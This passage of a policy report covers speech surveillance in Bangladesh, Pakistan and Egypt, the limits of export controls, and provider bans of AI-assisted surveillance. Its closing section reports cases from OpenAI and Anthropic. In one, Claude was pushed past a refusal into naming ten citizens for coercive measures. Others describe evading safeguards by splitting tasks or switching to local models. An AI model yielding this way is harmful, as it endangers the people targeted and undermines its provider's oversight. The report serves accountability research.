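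A further draft followed in September. Its section 26A would punish spreading rumours and disinformation online with up to ten years in prison, a fine of 4 million taka, or both, according to Front Line Defenders' *Draft Cyber Protection (Amendment) Act 2026 poses serious risk*, a statement by four rights groups. Pakistan's false information offence, also section 26A, carries up to three years. The draft would also make some offences non-bailable and let more authorities ask for content to be blocked. The four groups say its vague terms, such as "humiliation" and "fake news", resemble those of the DSA.

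The government moved more slowly this time, with the prime minister sending the draft back from the cabinet for consultation. On 24 November the law minister, Md. Asaduzzaman, discussed it with foreign diplomats and invited written comments for another week, according to Manab Zamin's *আপত্তি-সুপারিশ বিবেচনায় নিয়েই চূড়ান্ত হবে সাইবার সুরক্ষা আইন* (2026). He argued that the constitution and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both allow reasonable restrictions on speech, and said the government would not exceed them. The covenant also requires restrictions to be necessary and clearly defined, and the rights groups dispute whether the draft meets those requirements.

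### What repeal achieved

The 2025 repeal helped people who were already accused. More than a thousand open speech cases lost their legal basis, and convictions were cancelled. The 2023 replacement had changed the law's name but left its offences almost intact, and police went on opening speech cases. The 2025 repeal made a difference because it removed particular offences and included a clause that ended the old cases.

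It is harder to tell whether the repeal reduced new prosecutions, because Hasina's government fell nine months before the ordinance and any drop could come from the change of rulers instead of the change of law. If monthly case numbers showed that new speech cases had already collapsed in late 2024, while the offences were still in force, the repeal would explain less of the drop. In July 2026, after the repeal, Amnesty International said that people were still being arrested simply for criticising the government online, according to The Daily Observer's *Amnesty urges govt to protect freedom of expression* (2026). Police may be able to make such arrests under other laws, such as the Anti-Terrorism Act, which the interim government widened in the same month that it dropped the nine sections.

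Repeal was unlikely to end the monitoring, because the cybercrime laws had never been its main legal basis. Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, Tech Global Institute's executive director, told The Daily Star that as many as 22 laws permitted the purchases, including the Telecommunications Act of 2001. Her colleague Shahzeb Mahmood counted at least four laws and more than a dozen guidelines under which agencies can authorise monitoring. The counts may differ because they measure different things, but on either count a government could repeal every speech offence and still have the legal power to monitor.

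Surveillance equipment also takes much longer to rebuild than a criminal offence. The state assembled its equipment over a decade at a cost of nearly $190 million, whereas the June amendment went through committee and parliament in three days. A later government that inherits the equipment, trained staff and stored data would only need to restore the offence. Dismantling the equipment or deleting the data would be much harder to reverse, but none of the reforms since 2024 appears to have required either.

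## Pakistan's national firewall and the limits of export controls

Like Bangladesh, Pakistan bought its surveillance equipment abroad, but much more is known about who sold it. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) describes a national firewall that inspects and blocks internet traffic, and an interception system that gives state agencies calls, text messages and browsing data. The suppliers are in Canada, China, France, Germany, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States. All of these countries have export controls, which require companies to get a government licence before selling certain goods, software or services abroad, but the controls stopped neither system. The firewall's Canadian supplier left in 2023, and a Chinese company installed a stronger firewall the same year.

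### The firewall and the phone taps

The PTA runs the firewall, which is officially called the Web Monitoring System. Its equipment is installed in large exchanges and where international cables enter the country. Like some of Bangladesh's equipment, it relies on deep packet inspection, which can read only unencrypted data, as Dawn explained. However, encryption usually leaves the site's name visible.

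The firewall can therefore slow or block all of Facebook, but not an individual post. According to Amnesty International, the first version was meant to crawl the web for keywords and block "immoral" content, but the technology of the time wasn't good enough.

The current version of the firewall can block VPNs and up to two million active connections at once. Using the national identity database, it can also show which phone and SIM card someone used to visit a site. Operators can read email where a mail server doesn't encrypt it, and can insert spyware into unencrypted downloads.

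Phone and internet companies must install the interception system, called the Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS), as a condition of operating, and the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority told them to pay for it. An officer enters a phone number and gets that phone's calls, text messages and location. A connected monitoring centre also shows whom the person called and when, which sites they visited, and whether they used WhatsApp or a VPN. Since 2024, officers of grade 18 or higher in two intelligence agencies have had unlimited access without a warrant. The Fair Trial Act required a warrant before then, but Amnesty International found from court records that nobody had ever obtained one for information stored in the system.

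Like Bangladesh's interception equipment, both systems are mainly useful once a post has attracted attention. If an officer knows who wrote it, the officer can use LIMS to see whom that person talks to. If the author is anonymous, an officer could in principle check who was connected to the platform at the minute the post appeared. Millions of people might have been connected when one Facebook post appeared, but far fewer would have been connected for all of twenty posts by the same account. The charge would then usually fall under PECA, as in the cases already described.

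A journalist told Amnesty International that after he published a story on corruption, officials asked people he had phoned why he had called them. LIMS could have identified these contacts, but so could ordinary phone company records.

### Four million people

The widely reported figure that Pakistan can watch more than four million people at once comes from the PTA, which said that telecom companies must ensure that up to 2% of their customers can be put under surveillance. Dawn's *Pakistani authorities allegedly spying on millions through mass surveillance systems* (2025) reports this requirement, but its opening sentence turns it into an allegation that the authorities have been watching over four million citizens.

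Four million is the capacity, and there is no public count of the people the agencies actually watch. The number at any moment could be much smaller, but the total over a year could be larger because an agency can drop one target and add another. The 2% figure applies to customers, so someone with two SIM cards may count twice.

The Lawful Intercept Management System (LIMS) came to light because recordings of private calls by politicians and other public figures were leaked online between 2022 and 2023. Bushra Bibi, the wife of former prime minister Imran Khan, was among those affected and brought a case in the Islamabad High Court. The defence ministry and the intelligence agencies denied that they could tap phones. The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority (PTA) then acknowledged that it had ordered telecom companies to install LIMS for "designated agencies", according to The New Arab's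 *Pakistan spying on millions through phone-tapping, firewall, Amnesty says* (2025).

The government is more open about the firewall. The information technology minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, told a Senate committee on 1 December 2026 that the firewall and the "web management system" protect the country's digital infrastructure, according to Radio Pakistan's *Cybersecurity measures essential to economic stability* (2026).

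### Trade records and a leak

Amnesty International's evidence on the suppliers comes mainly from commercial trade databases, which record who shipped what to whom, and from leaked internal files of the Chinese supplier, Geedge Networks. The trade records show, for example, that Datafusion of the UAE sent interception hardware to the mobile operators Jazz, Zong, Telenor and Ufone between 2014 and 2024. They are good evidence of a sale but give little information about its size or purpose. Profit's *Global tech firms enabled Pakistan’s mass surveillance and censorship infrastructure* (2025) notes that the declared values often look too low or are missing.

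A leaked internal document describes the Pakistani installation as of 8 December 2023. It names a gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges and a cable landing station, and mentions 650,000 entries for web addresses. News reports in September 2025 said that Pakistan was "currently" blocking about 650,000 links. That figure probably comes from the same document, which would make it almost two years old when the reports appeared.

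Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) have since tested part of this from outside. For *Geedge Cases*, they extracted 6.9 million working domain names from the 572-gigabyte leak and tried to reach each one from a connection in Pakistan. At the start of an encrypted connection, the user's device normally sends the site's name unencrypted. The researchers treated a connection that broke off at that point as a sign of blocking. They found 113,796 blocked domains, 87% of which were missing from the lists that censorship researchers normally test.

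The result confirms that Pakistan blocks sites on a large scale, but it doesn't prove that Geedge's equipment does the blocking. The domains came from throughout the leak, including traffic data from Ethiopia and a list of adult sites, and the leak contains few blocklists. Broken connections are also a less reliable sign of blocking than the test the researchers could use in China. Because they repeated each test 25 times to catch sites that fail only sometimes, the total may include some ordinary network faults.

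Much of the blocking probably has nothing to do with politics. Volunteers compiled a separate list of 670 sites they considered likely targets in Pakistan, such as news media and human rights groups, and only 28 were blocked. But a few blocks can matter a great deal around an election. Just before the February 2024 election, the Open Observatory of Network Interference found that the site of Khan's party, the site listing its candidates and the investigative outlet Fact Focus were all unreachable. Amnesty International concluded that the new firewall was working effectively, but the measurements don't identify which equipment blocked the sites, and the older equipment could block sites too.

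### The suppliers and their answers

Amnesty International wrote to 20 companies.

| Company | What it supplied | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandvine, Canada (now AppLogic Networks) | The first firewall | It has complaint procedures to prevent misuse |
| Geedge Networks, China | The firewall since 2023 | None |
| Niagara Networks, US | Hardware that copies traffic from fibre cables | It follows US export rules and often doesn't know who the end customers are |
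| Thales, France | Software that manages Geedge's licences | Geedge is a client, but Thales has nothing to do with the surveillance |
| Utimaco, Germany | The interception software | It answered early questions but not the letter with the findings |
| Datafusion, UAE | The monitoring centres | It sells them only to law enforcement and doesn't make LIMS |

Sandvine's equipment reached at least three Pakistani companies with government business: Inbox Business Technologies, SN Skies and A Hamson. The PTA put the firewall out to tender in 2018, but there was no public tender for its successor, whose funding is unclear. Media reports say that the government diverted 5 billion rupees (about $18 million) to the successor, but they name two different public funds as the source.

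Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. Geedge built the early version of the new system partly on Sandvine's old machines and reused Niagara's hardware. A Hamson, which had imported Sandvine's equipment, helped install and maintain the system. Servers came from ELINC China, a subsidiary of the state-owned China Electronics Corporation. The first Trump administration had already placed US restrictions on another subsidiary of the group, CEIEC, after it exported firewall technology to Venezuela, but this did not stop ELINC from shipping servers to Pakistan.

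Niagara's answer may well be true, since a device that copies traffic has many uses and the company sells mainly to banks, hospitals and energy firms. But a seller who doesn't know the end customer can't know whether the sale needs a licence on human rights grounds. Datafusion's statement that it doesn't make LIMS is consistent with Amnesty International's account, which attributes the software to Utimaco. The statement doesn't explain why monitoring centres meant for law enforcement serve the armed forces and an intelligence agency.

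Amnesty International says that Geedge's machines won't run without a licensing component from the French company Thales. Thales replied that they don't depend on it, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (2025). Both could be right if Geedge's product ships with a check for a Thales licence that Geedge could remove. In that case, France could disrupt the firewall by cutting Geedge off, but only until Geedge's programmers wrote a replacement.

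### What the export rules cover

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on a common list of weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Each member puts the list into its own law and decides for itself whether to license each sale. China, Pakistan and the UAE are not members.

The list includes equipment for intercepting mobile phones, software for monitoring centres and systems for internet surveillance. It covers internet surveillance systems only if they work on something like a national network, extract and index the content of messages or data about them, and let the operator search for a particular person and map that person's contacts. Systems designed for marketing or managing network quality are exempt. Sandvine could therefore argue that a traffic management product fell outside the list, even if a censor could use it to block newspapers.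 Deep packet inspection does have ordinary uses, such as keeping video calls running on a crowded network.

The EU's *Regulation 2021/821* tries to close this gap. Its annex largely repeats the Wassenaar list, and its Article 5 adds a "catch-all" for unlisted cyber-surveillance items. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, earlier EU catch-alls covered only weapons of mass destruction, military use in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military equipment. Under the 2021 regulation's preamble, authorities should consider in particular the risk of internal repression and serious human rights violations (European Union, 2021).

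Under Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence for a cyber-surveillance item once a national authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for repression. The official EUR-Lex summary, *Dual-use export controls*, suggests a broader rule, under which any such item likely to serve repression needs a licence. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Exporters that check little are less likely to learn of such uses and may never have to notify anyone.

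The European Commission's October 2024 guidelines on these checks aren't legally binding, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls*. The catch-all also covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance, and the preamble excludes purely commercial uses, according to Akin's *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5*.

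It isn't publicly known whether Germany licensed the LIMS sales under these rules, decided they needed no licence, or never looked at them. Utimaco is in the EU, but Datafusion, which sold the system to Pakistan's operators, is in the UAE. An export from Germany to Datafusion would look like a sale to the UAE unless the licensing office asked where the software would end up. The German government refused to answer questions in parliament about export licences for the two companies. Germany's licensing office and its Canadian counterpart acknowledged Amnesty International's letters but answered none of its questions.

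The US Entity List targets companies instead of goods. Officials from several departments, chaired by Commerce, add a foreign company by majority vote, and US technology can then reach that company only under licence. This restricts the company's own sales only indirectly. Listing Sandvine threatened its supply of the American parts and software its products needed, but did not forbid it to sell to Egypt.

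### Sandvine in Egypt

Sandvine's equipment had a public record of misuse long before any government acted. In March 2018, Citizen Lab's *Bad Traffic* reported that deep packet inspection devices on Türk Telekom's network were redirecting hundreds of users in Turkey and Syria to government spyware when they tried to download ordinary Windows programs. In Egypt, similar devices redirected users to advertising and cryptocurrency mining, apparently to make money. Blue Coat, a US maker of filtering equipment, had faced comparable questions in 2014, when press reports linked one of its resellers to the Egyptian Interior Ministry's social media monitoring tender. Blue Coat denied supplying the system.

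The Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List on 27 February 2024, almost six years after *Bad Traffic*. According to the Federal Register notice (2024), Egypt's government used the company's technology to monitor the web on a mass scale, block news, and target political actors and human rights activists. Supplying Sandvine with anything covered by US export rules now required a licence, with a presumption that officials would refuse it.

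The Commerce Department removed Sandvine from the Entity List on 21 October 2024, within eight months of adding it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), the company had left 32 non-democratic countries, was leaving 24 more, had changed its leadership and had set up a committee to vet sales. Officials presented these reforms as proof that listing works. Access Now, a digital rights group, criticized the decision. Its *Proceed with caution* (2024) conceded that targeted sanctions had influenced the company but warned against removing companies too early.

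Egypt was among the countries Sandvine had yet to leave. The company, now called AppLogic Networks (2026), says it left its Egyptian government customers by 31 March 2025 and all others in the country by the end of that year. The United States therefore gave up its strongest means of pressure more than five months before the company left the customer that had led to its listing. The company apparently kept its word in this case, and it still had a reason to, because the department could list it again.

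In February 2026 Access Now and ten other organisations, including EIPR, Masaar and Zawia3, wrote to the company in *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom*. They counted at least 630 sites still blocked in Egypt and asked the company to prove that it had left and to account for any equipment that remained. Their main example, the blocking of Zawia3, dates from 20 February 2025, before the company says it left its government customers, so it can't show what happened afterwards. But the continued blocking of hundreds of sites shows that Egypt still has some means of blocking them.

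AppLogic Networks replied that neither it nor Sandvine does business in Egypt or owns any hardware there. Suppliers normally stop owning machines once they sell them, so this doesn't settle whether the machines still run. The company also wrote that blocking and redirecting are separate features that need their own licence. If the Egyptian licences have expired and the machines enforce them, the features may have stopped working. The company could easily clear this up by saying when the licences ran out, but it hasn't.

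In Pakistan, Geedge ran its early system on machines that Sandvine had left behind, which suggests that another vendor can reuse such equipment. It isn't known whether Egypt kept Sandvine's machines running, bought a substitute or used other equipment it already had.

The company's new rule on where it sells also fits hybrid regimes badly. In its letter, the company excludes countries that indexes such as the EIU's class as authoritarian, but elsewhere it refers to selling only in democracies. The EIU classes Turkey and Bangladesh as hybrid regimes, which are neither. Turkey fails on the other index the company names, Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net*, which rates its internet as not free. The company could include or exclude a hybrid regime depending on which sentence of the letter it follows.

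### Whether the rules reach AI

All these rules deal with equipment that taps or filters communications. The speech monitoring described in earlier sections mostly needs software that sorts public posts, and neither the Wassenaar list nor the EU's has an entry for it. The closest entry, for monitoring software, covers searches of data that a telecom company hands over, but governments don't get public posts that way.

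| Item | Wassenaar and EU lists | EU catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Phone interception equipment | Yes | Not needed |
| National firewall | Only if it indexes content and searches by person | Possibly |
| Software that collects and classifies public posts | No | Possibly |
| Files of an open-weight language model | No | Hardly |

A European company that sold such software to a police force could still fall under Article 5. *The new rules for export control of cyber-surveillance items in the EU*, a study of the regulation, discusses open-source intelligence software, which collects and analyses public information, as an example of an unlisted item. An authority would first have to show that the software was specially designed for covert surveillance. The seller could answer that the posts are public and that companies use the same program to follow their brands. That answer would probably succeed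 for the commercial tools that AFTE suspects Egypt's police of using.

Model files are even harder to control. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the files of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open-weight ones. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Export rules also generally exempt software that anyone may download. Police can download open-weight models themselves, so there is often no sale to license.

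Governments control chips more closely than any other part of AI, but their rules are aimed mainly at China's computing power. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) describes a US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. US rules from October 2023 also require a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to Pakistan and Egypt. Classifying posts doesn't require such chips. Ten million posts a day, at 100 tokens each, come to about 11,600 tokens a second, which a handful of ordinary graphics cards could handle with a small model.

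The firewall may use some machine learning. In the leaked code, Sheffey and colleagues found a component called "intelligence-learning-engine" with plug-ins for finding VPN servers. Its name suggests that it learns to recognise a type of connection. They describe no comparable component that reads what people write. The keyword crawler that Pakistan wanted in 2018 would be much easier to build today, and it would not need Sandvine or Geedge.

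### Do the controls help?

Sandvine is the best evidence that export controls can work. It left 32 countries within eight months of losing access to US technology, and has since left more than 20 others. The restrictions worked because Sandvine depended on American suppliers and had an American owner, the investment firm Francisco Partners, which bought it in 2017. A Chinese company that runs its software on Chinese servers has much less to lose from similar restrictions.

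Pakistan is often cited as a success for the same policy. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) attributes Sandvine's exit from Pakistan to the political pressure of US sanctions. But Sandvine left in 2023 and the US didn't list it until February 2024, so the listing can't have caused the exit. Fear of a listing may have played a part, since the company was already under scrutiny. The officials who praised the listing spoke of the company as a whole.

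The usual objection to export controls is that another seller will replace the one that leaves. In Pakistan, Geedge replaced Sandvine, and its system can do more because it blocks VPNs, so Pakistanis trying to read blocked sites may be worse off than before Sandvine left. But the same cannot be assumed elsewhere. Pakistan is the only country where Geedge is known to have taken over from Sandvine. Sandvine left more than 50 countries, while the leak and related research identify only a handful of foreign customers for Geedge: Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Myanmar and one unidentified country. Fang also reportedly founded Geedge to sell Great Firewall technology as part of China's Belt and Road programme of foreign investment, so it would have looked for customers even if no Western company had withdrawn.

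A supplier's exit can also cut off updates and repairs, which a firewall needs because VPN developers keep changing their software. The evidence from Pakistan is mixed. Geedge used Sandvine's machines only in the early stages, so the old equipment did not last indefinitely. But a local firm that knew the machines was available, and Pakistan changed suppliers without any known period in which it could not block sites. Export controls would do more if every major supplier country applied them at once, but Pakistan's replacement came from a country that did not want to apply them.

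Resale weakens the controls further. German interception software reached Pakistan through the UAE, and Bangladesh bought much of its equipment through intermediaries in third countries. A licensing office can ask for a certificate naming the final user, but it has to trust the buyer who signs it and has little chance of inspecting the equipment once it is installed in Pakistan.

Amnesty International traced the supply chain in Pakistan through subscription trade databases and files taken from Geedge. The licensing offices, which should have had the best records, gave Amnesty nothing, although supporters of licensing also argue that it exposes sellers by putting sales on record. Publishing each licence for surveillance equipment, with the seller, product and final user, would give journalists and members of parliament most of the information they now have to reconstruct. Governments usually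 object that this would reveal trade secrets and, for police equipment, methods. Those concerns are reasonable for technical details, but they are a poor reason to hide that a sale took place.

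## Surveillance tools planned with ChatGPT and the limits of provider policies

Export rules barely cover the language models that can sort posts. The companies that run these models for customers are another possible check, because they can ban surveillance in their terms, look for violations and close the accounts responsible. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both do this and publish some of the cases they find. The OpenAI cases described here all have links to China. In most of them, users wanted help planning, selling or writing up monitoring that ran on other systems.

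### Four cases from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a program called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the program collected posts and comments from platforms such as X, Facebook, YouTube and Telegram and looked for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights demonstrations. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the results had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

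Someone using one of the accounts asked ChatGPT to correct code for the tool. The model that appeared most often in that code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on its own models and couldn't tell whether anyone had put it to use. Its ban therefore ended the group's access to ChatGPT for help with writing and programming, but didn't remove the model that would analyze the posts. Bazaid and Zubiaga used the same Llama model to filter their Arabic comments, so it can do at least a rough first sort.

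OpenAI hasn't said what first drew its attention to these accounts. It linked them to China because the users wrote in Chinese and were active during mainland business hours. The volume and variety of their requests suggested that people were typing them by hand.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) described two more users who wanted documents for surveillance tools. One asked for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The other, who probably had a connection to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people classed as high-risk and linked to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. Neither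 asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that a Chinese agency had used either tool. Banning users doesn't stop them from using proposals they have already copied.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who has since become prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's investigators then found small numbers of posts on X and other sites using a hashtag from the status report, which suggests that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

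That campaign was propaganda, but the user's other status reports covered the pursuit of critics. One described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. According to others, 300 people in the user's province worked on these operations, and teams there had experimented with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines. The reports mentioned using AI for tasks including monitoring and profiling. OpenAI couldn't verify the claims about the models, and officials have reason to exaggerate in reports to their superiors. The user had ChatGPT edit the reports. When OpenAI banned the account, it ended that help but could no longer see what the user was doing.

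OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in which accounts using the vocabulary of China's public security system asked ChatGPT to outline an AI system for monitoring online opinion. The system would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it. The accounts mostly produced political comments and cartoons. A later OpenAI report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers Russian and Iranian influence campaigns.

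### Posts sorted by a hosted model

Several of Anthropic's customers went further and ran part of the surveillance on its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company found between January and July. In one, a contractor probably working for Chinese government clients had Claude score posts and news articles by political sensitivity and turn them into official briefings. The system processed roughly 15 to 30 foreign news articles a day, and some of the briefings recommended enforcement measures.

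In another operation, a city's cyber police unit in China used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to follow online opinion, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. A police academy student asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. Claude refused at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring of their communications.

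One of two Iranian units used Claude to help analyse 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Anthropic also banned an account acting for S2T, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The account had sent Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating.

These cases are much stronger evidence of AI sorting political speech than anything available for Pakistan, Egypt or Bangladesh, where whether anyone runs a classifier on posts is still a guess. They cover classification and even referral, since the student's guidance matched named people with measures against them. But outsiders can't check the conversations, and Anthropic is more confident about what users asked than about whom they worked for, with only medium confidence that the contractor served government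 clients.

Anthropic's safeguards also worked unevenly. In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude complied over many sessions without anyone intervening.

### The five countries in these reports

None of the OpenAI cases above involves a police force or ministry from Pakistan, Malaysia, Egypt, Turkey or Bangladesh, and Anthropic's report names no confirmed state customer from any of those countries.

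The closest case involves Malaysia. Anthropic banned an account that had used Claude to build an election manipulation platform, which it traced to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts on X. It profiled voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies around race, religion and royalty, subjects that Malaysia's communications regulator polices online. One request was for a million artificial views for the prime minister's account. The operators also pursued a contract with the regulator. Anthropic doesn't say what the contract would have covered, and it found no evidence that they got one. They presented the platform as a tool against disinformation, which a regulator might buy.

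The remaining cases are less closely linked, since none involves one of the five governments monitoring its citizens' posts. One person in Bangladesh rotated among 29 Claude accounts to write fake news supporting the Awami League, which was out of power. A user in Pakistan whom OpenAI connected to a for-hire operator took part in a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. A Chinese state security bureau asked Claude about venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

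The absence is only weak evidence that these governments don't use such models. OpenAI described its October 2025 cases as a limited snapshot and chose to focus on China. It also doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so an official there has to use a VPN, and a request in Chinese full of police jargon stands out. An officer in Lahore or Cairo can open an ordinary account, and a request to summarize the day's posts about bread prices looks like one from a journalist or market researcher. A unit that used a local model or a contractor's software might never appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records.

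### What the rules forbid

An earlier version of OpenAI's usage policies, which the software company Databricks keeps in its documentation, forbids customers to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without authorisation. It also forbids national security or intelligence uses unless OpenAI has approved them. These rules leave room for police to monitor speech, because a public Facebook post calling a minister a thief isn't private, and an interior ministry could argue that it isn't sensitive either.

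In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it will not support "mass domestic surveillance" or uses that evade legal oversight. It plans to review government proposals through a set process and build up precedents. The word "mass" would cover a system that sorts all of a country's posts, but it might not cover a search limited to a few hundred known critics, where a classifier's flags are also most precise.

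OpenAI's business terms also forbid customers to break "any applicable laws". In a hybrid regime, this clause does little to restrain the police, because an officer who finds a post that is illegal under Pakistan's or Egypt's cybercrime law is enforcing the law. The clause could even work against critics. If a Turkish magazine used ChatGPT to draft satire about the president and prosecutors treated the text as an insult, the magazine might be breaking the law and therefore OpenAI's terms.

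Anthropic's rules have been more specific. Gizmodo quotes a version that bans tracking a person's communication "without their consent" and analysing content "to censor on behalf of a government organization". The second ban covers much of what a blocking authority such as Pakistan's PTA does, even where local law permits it. An older version of Anthropic's policy barred all law enforcement use, except that US agencies could use its models for tasks such as accounting and summarising documents. If the company knows who its customer is, a rule based on the customer's identity should be easier to apply than one that depends on whether surveillance is "mass".

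In September, Anthropic said its policy prohibited profiling, scoring and building dossiers on activists, journalists and political dissidents. Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, reports that Anthropic's rules frustrated the FBI, the Secret Service and the US immigration agency, and strained the company's relations with the Trump administration. The current wording may differ from the versions cited here, because ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, has recorded a policy dated 12 November 2026.

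A government can run an open-weight model without an account, under the developer's licence. Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to Llama, so a police unit that broke the policy would breach the licence, but Meta would have to find out before it could act. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, and Alibaba released most versions of Qwen2.5 under the Apache 2.0 licence. Both licences allow use for any purpose, so a government that used one of these models to sort its citizens' posts would not break the developer's terms.

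### What a company can see

What a developer can enforce depends on what it can see, and that depends on how the police reach the model.

| How the police use the model | What the developer can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| An account with the developer | Requests, answers and account details | Refuse, ban the account, publish the case |
| A cloud company that resells the model | Depends on the contract, possibly no requests at all | Ask the cloud company to act |
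| A contractor's product built on the model | The contractor's requests, but often not the client | Ban the contractor |
| A downloaded copy | Nothing | Nothing directly |

Suppose an officer with an ordinary account pastes in 50 posts and asks which ones insult the president. The developer receives the text along with the account's identity and IP address. Automated checks can flag the request, and staff can then compare it with the account's other requests and with similar accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company also detects misuse through tips from partners and open sources. Users sometimes identify themselves, as the Iranian propagandists in Anthropic's report did when they repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for.

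The provider still sees only what passes through its service, so it doesn't know how the officer collected the posts or what happened to the people who wrote them. Users can also hide a project by splitting it up. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less well when the work came in small pieces. Users don't need to do this to sort posts, because a single batch with the instruction "label each post positive or negative" looks like ordinary marketing research. Turkey's Interior Ministry sorted millions of posts about wildfires into roughly those categories.

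Cloud companies also sell access to many of these models. Requests then go to the cloud company's systems, and its contract with the developer determines who keeps the records and who checks them. The cloud company can pass on the developer's rules, as Databricks does by publishing OpenAI's, but whoever holds the records has to enforce them. Anthropic also describes brokers who illegally resell access through stolen customer keys, so that the activity appears under the key owner's name.

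A contractor can hide a government customer from the AI developer. OpenAI's business terms forbid business customers to let their own users break its policies, which makes the contractor responsible for what a ministry does with the product. But the developer may see only millions of posts arriving from a company that sells "media analysis", without learning that a police force reads the results. Anthropic identified S2T but could only say that the company was probably building systems for Arabic-speaking customers in the Gulf. If the brand-tracking tools that AFTE suspects Egypt's police of using relied on a hosted model, the police searches would be mixed in with those of companies tracking their brands.

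When police run a downloaded model, their requests never leave their machines. OpenAI learned of Llama's use in the "Peer Review" tool only because someone pasted the tool's code into ChatGPT. If the programmer had asked a local model for help instead, neither OpenAI nor Meta would have known about it.

### Delay or a change of model

In Mali, an AI provider's ban came too late to stop a surveillance system. According to Anthropic, a single user, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to write most of a platform called Lakana 360, which covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the software, but the platform already ran on local servers with local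 models. Lakana 360 is an interception system, closer to Pakistan's LIMS than to a system that monitors public posts, but a government could also switch to a local model in a system that sorts posts.

*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, some users moved to open-source models after the company's safeguards or bans created too much friction. His statement is credible because a company has little reason to invent a limit on its own enforcement. The article also notes that all the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its newer, more powerful ones. These operators didn't need the best available model, so a freely downloadable substitute is more likely to be good enough.

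Models that anyone can run locally are probably good enough for sorting posts. In the Turkish and Arabic tests described earlier, they came close to OpenAI's hosted models. A police unit that lost access to a hosted model would probably lose only a few points of accuracy, which would matter little to an office with more flagged posts than it can pursue.

The switch takes little work. The "Peer Review" code used Ollama, a free program that runs downloaded models on a user's own computer and accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service. A programmer may only have to change the address and the model's name, then retest the instructions. A unit that wants the accuracy of a fine-tuned model also needs labelled posts and someone to do the training, though police with years of case files have plenty of examples.

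Building the system around the model takes more skill, and a ban probably does more to hinder that work. The consultant in Mali used Claude in place of a team of engineers. Open-weight models can also write code, but losing a strong hosted model would set back a lone programmer who depends on it. A ban is therefore most useful before the software works. Anthropic banned S2T's account at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the system had been used on real targets. The ban may only have delayed S2T, however, because journalists had found a similar S2T product in a leaked brochure in 2023.

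Chinese users' persistence also suggests that losing access to ChatGPT is a real setback. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls it ironic that the operators used American AI, since the "cyber special operations" strategy emphasises locally run Chinese models. OpenAI couldn't determine why they used it. People who go through a VPN and risk a ban presumably get something from ChatGPT that their own tools don't provide as easily, perhaps better English.

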